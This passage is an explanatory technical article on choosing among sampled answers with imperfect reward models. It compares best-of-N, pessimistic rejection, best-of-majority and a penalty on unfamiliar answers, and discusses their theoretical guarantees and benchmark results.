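| Best-of-N, stopped at N = 11 | 0.83 |
| Soft best-of-N, β = 12 | 0.83 |
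| Pessimistic rejection, cutoff at the 78th percentile | 0.86 |
| Random choice from the top eighth | 0.87 |
| Best-of-N after repairing the scorer's top 1% | 1.00 |

All of the rules prevent the collapse, but only repairing the scorer lets quality keep rising with N. If a rule uses only the scorer's ranking, the expected quality of its answers is a weighted average of the quality at each rank, so it cannot exceed the quality at the best rank. In the worked diagnosis, 74% of the programs in the best band of the reward model's ranking were correct. No rule based on that ranking alone could have done much better than 74%, although the stored programs included a correct one for 95% of tasks.

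Choosing the settings also requires information about the scorer. A developer who picked from the top hundredth instead of the top eighth would do no better than with unlimited best-of-N.

### Is plain best-of-N suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N falls short of the best possible method even when the developer chooses N well. Sriraman and Block prove that, with the right N, it matches the best possible method to within a logarithmic factor. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, which reach different conclusions because they measure success and scorer error differently.

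Huang and colleagues measure the average true quality of the returned answers. They assume the developer knows the scorer's mean squared error, ε², and the generator's coverage, C. In the worst case, every method loses at least a quarter of √(Cε²) compared with an ideal system. Their pessimistic rule comes within a constant factor of this limit. Best-of-N, with N chosen to minimise their earlier bound, loses about (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the best-of-N loss is 0.10, compared with about 0.03 for the pessimistic rule.

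Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the returned answer beats a random answer from the generator. They define the scorer's error as the share of random answer pairs it ranks in the wrong order, or one minus its pairwise accuracy. They argue that comparing pairs matches how developers train reward models and how people judge open-ended answers. Squared error can also mislead, because doubling every score changes the error without changing which answer best-of-N returns.

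The two measures of success differ most when a few answers are far better than the rest. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worth 1 and the others are worth at most 0.01. A method that always returns an answer from the 99th percentile beats a random answer 99% of the time, but it misses almost all of the available value. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the cases that make best-of-N look poor depend on such rare, valuable answers, which have little effect on the win rate.

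The choice therefore depends on the task. The win rate suits a writing assistant whose users compare drafts, while average quality is better for a system that searches for rare discoveries. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both analyses find that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

Neither analysis supports raising N indefinitely with an imperfect scorer. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-N, while it levelled off with their pessimistic rule. However, Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-N with a well-tuned N mostly matched or beat the pessimistic rule in those experiments, or needed fewer samples. They expect developers to keep using best-of-N unless they need a guarantee that quality will not fall.

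### Discarding rare answers

A system can use how often each answer appears in the sample, as well as its score. On mathematics problems, the wrong answers that score highest are usually rare, so discarding rare answers before ranking removes many of them. In *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the system groups solutions that reach the same final answer, drops any group whose share of the sample is below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest average score.

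Suppose 20% of solutions reach the correct answer, two wrong answers account for 30% each, and the rest are spread among hundreds of rare wrong answers. Majority voting picks one of the two common wrong answers. If the reward model ranks the correct answer above both of them but overrates a few of the rare ones, best-of-N fails once N is large enough that the samples include an overrated answer. Best-of-majority discards the rare answers and then picks the highest-scoring one left, which is correct. Cobbe and colleagues use the reverse order, selecting the top-ranked solutions by score and then voting among them.

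Di and colleagues tested the method on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-4B to generate 500 solutions to each and a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score them. Best-of-N was right on 83.6% of problems, majority voting on 86.4%, and best-of-majority on 86.0% to 87.4%, depending on the threshold. Majority voting alone therefore gave most of the improvement over best-of-N, and the best result exceeded it by only five problems. The difference was larger on AIME competition problems, where best-of-N tended to get worse as N rose to 2,000. With at least 200 samples, best-of-majority was more accurate than both alternatives and did not clearly decline.

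The method's guarantee assumes that a problem has a single correct answer and that the threshold is three quarters of that answer's true frequency. A developer rarely knows this frequency, which varies from problem to problem. The best threshold in the MATH test was 1.5%, so the system would usually discard a correct answer that appeared in 1% of solutions, however highly the reward model rated it. Drawing hundreds of samples could help most on problems where the correct answer is this rare. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, which rules out essays and most other open-ended writing.

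### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike their training examples. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* estimates how unfamiliar each answer is and lowers its score accordingly. This reverses the reinforcement learning idea of rewarding a system for exploring situations it cannot yet predict.

A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal features, before it produces a score. The developer freezes the reward model and trains a second, smaller network to predict these features from the same text. The training data consists of ordinary answers from the generator and needs no correctness labels. The predictor becomes accurate on familiar answers, but it tends to make larger errors on unusual ones. The adjusted score is

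reward model's score − λ × prediction error,

where the prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system rescales the scores and errors so that typical values are comparable. If λ is 0.5, an unusual answer with a score of 3 and an error of 4 ends up with 1. A more typical answer with a score of 2 and an error of 0.5 ends up with 1.75 and wins.

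The team used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and a small open reward model called OASST. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512, the largest they tried.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
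| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score removed most of the fall in accuracy and raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points. Unlike rules that use only the reward model's ranking, the penalty can reorder the answers, because it adds information about how typical each one is. The paper's text describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, but the table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

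On the other two tasks, the reward model was so poor that the penalty worked better alone than combined with it. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by the combined score still lost 7.5 points by N = 512. A developer would need labelled answers from the new task to discover that the reward model was making selection worse and to adjust the weights of the two scores.

Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but gave lower accuracy at large N, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well. Predicting the features of a random, untrained network was much less effective than predicting the reward model's. When the penalty made up 80% of the combined score, accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9% with random features and 81.0% with the reward model's.

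Part of the benefit may come simply from formatting, because the prompt told the generator to end with its answer in a fixed format and the penalty favoured answers that complied. In one published example, a long, wrong solution without the required ending fell from first out of 1,000 in the reward model's ranking to 996th once the penalty was applied. In another, a short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th to first. A developer could check how much of the gain comes from formatting by rerunning best-of-N with badly formatted answers removed before ranking. The experiments also used a small generator and small reward models, so the gains may differ with stronger ones. On open-ended tasks, the penalty might reject an excellent answer just because it is unusual.
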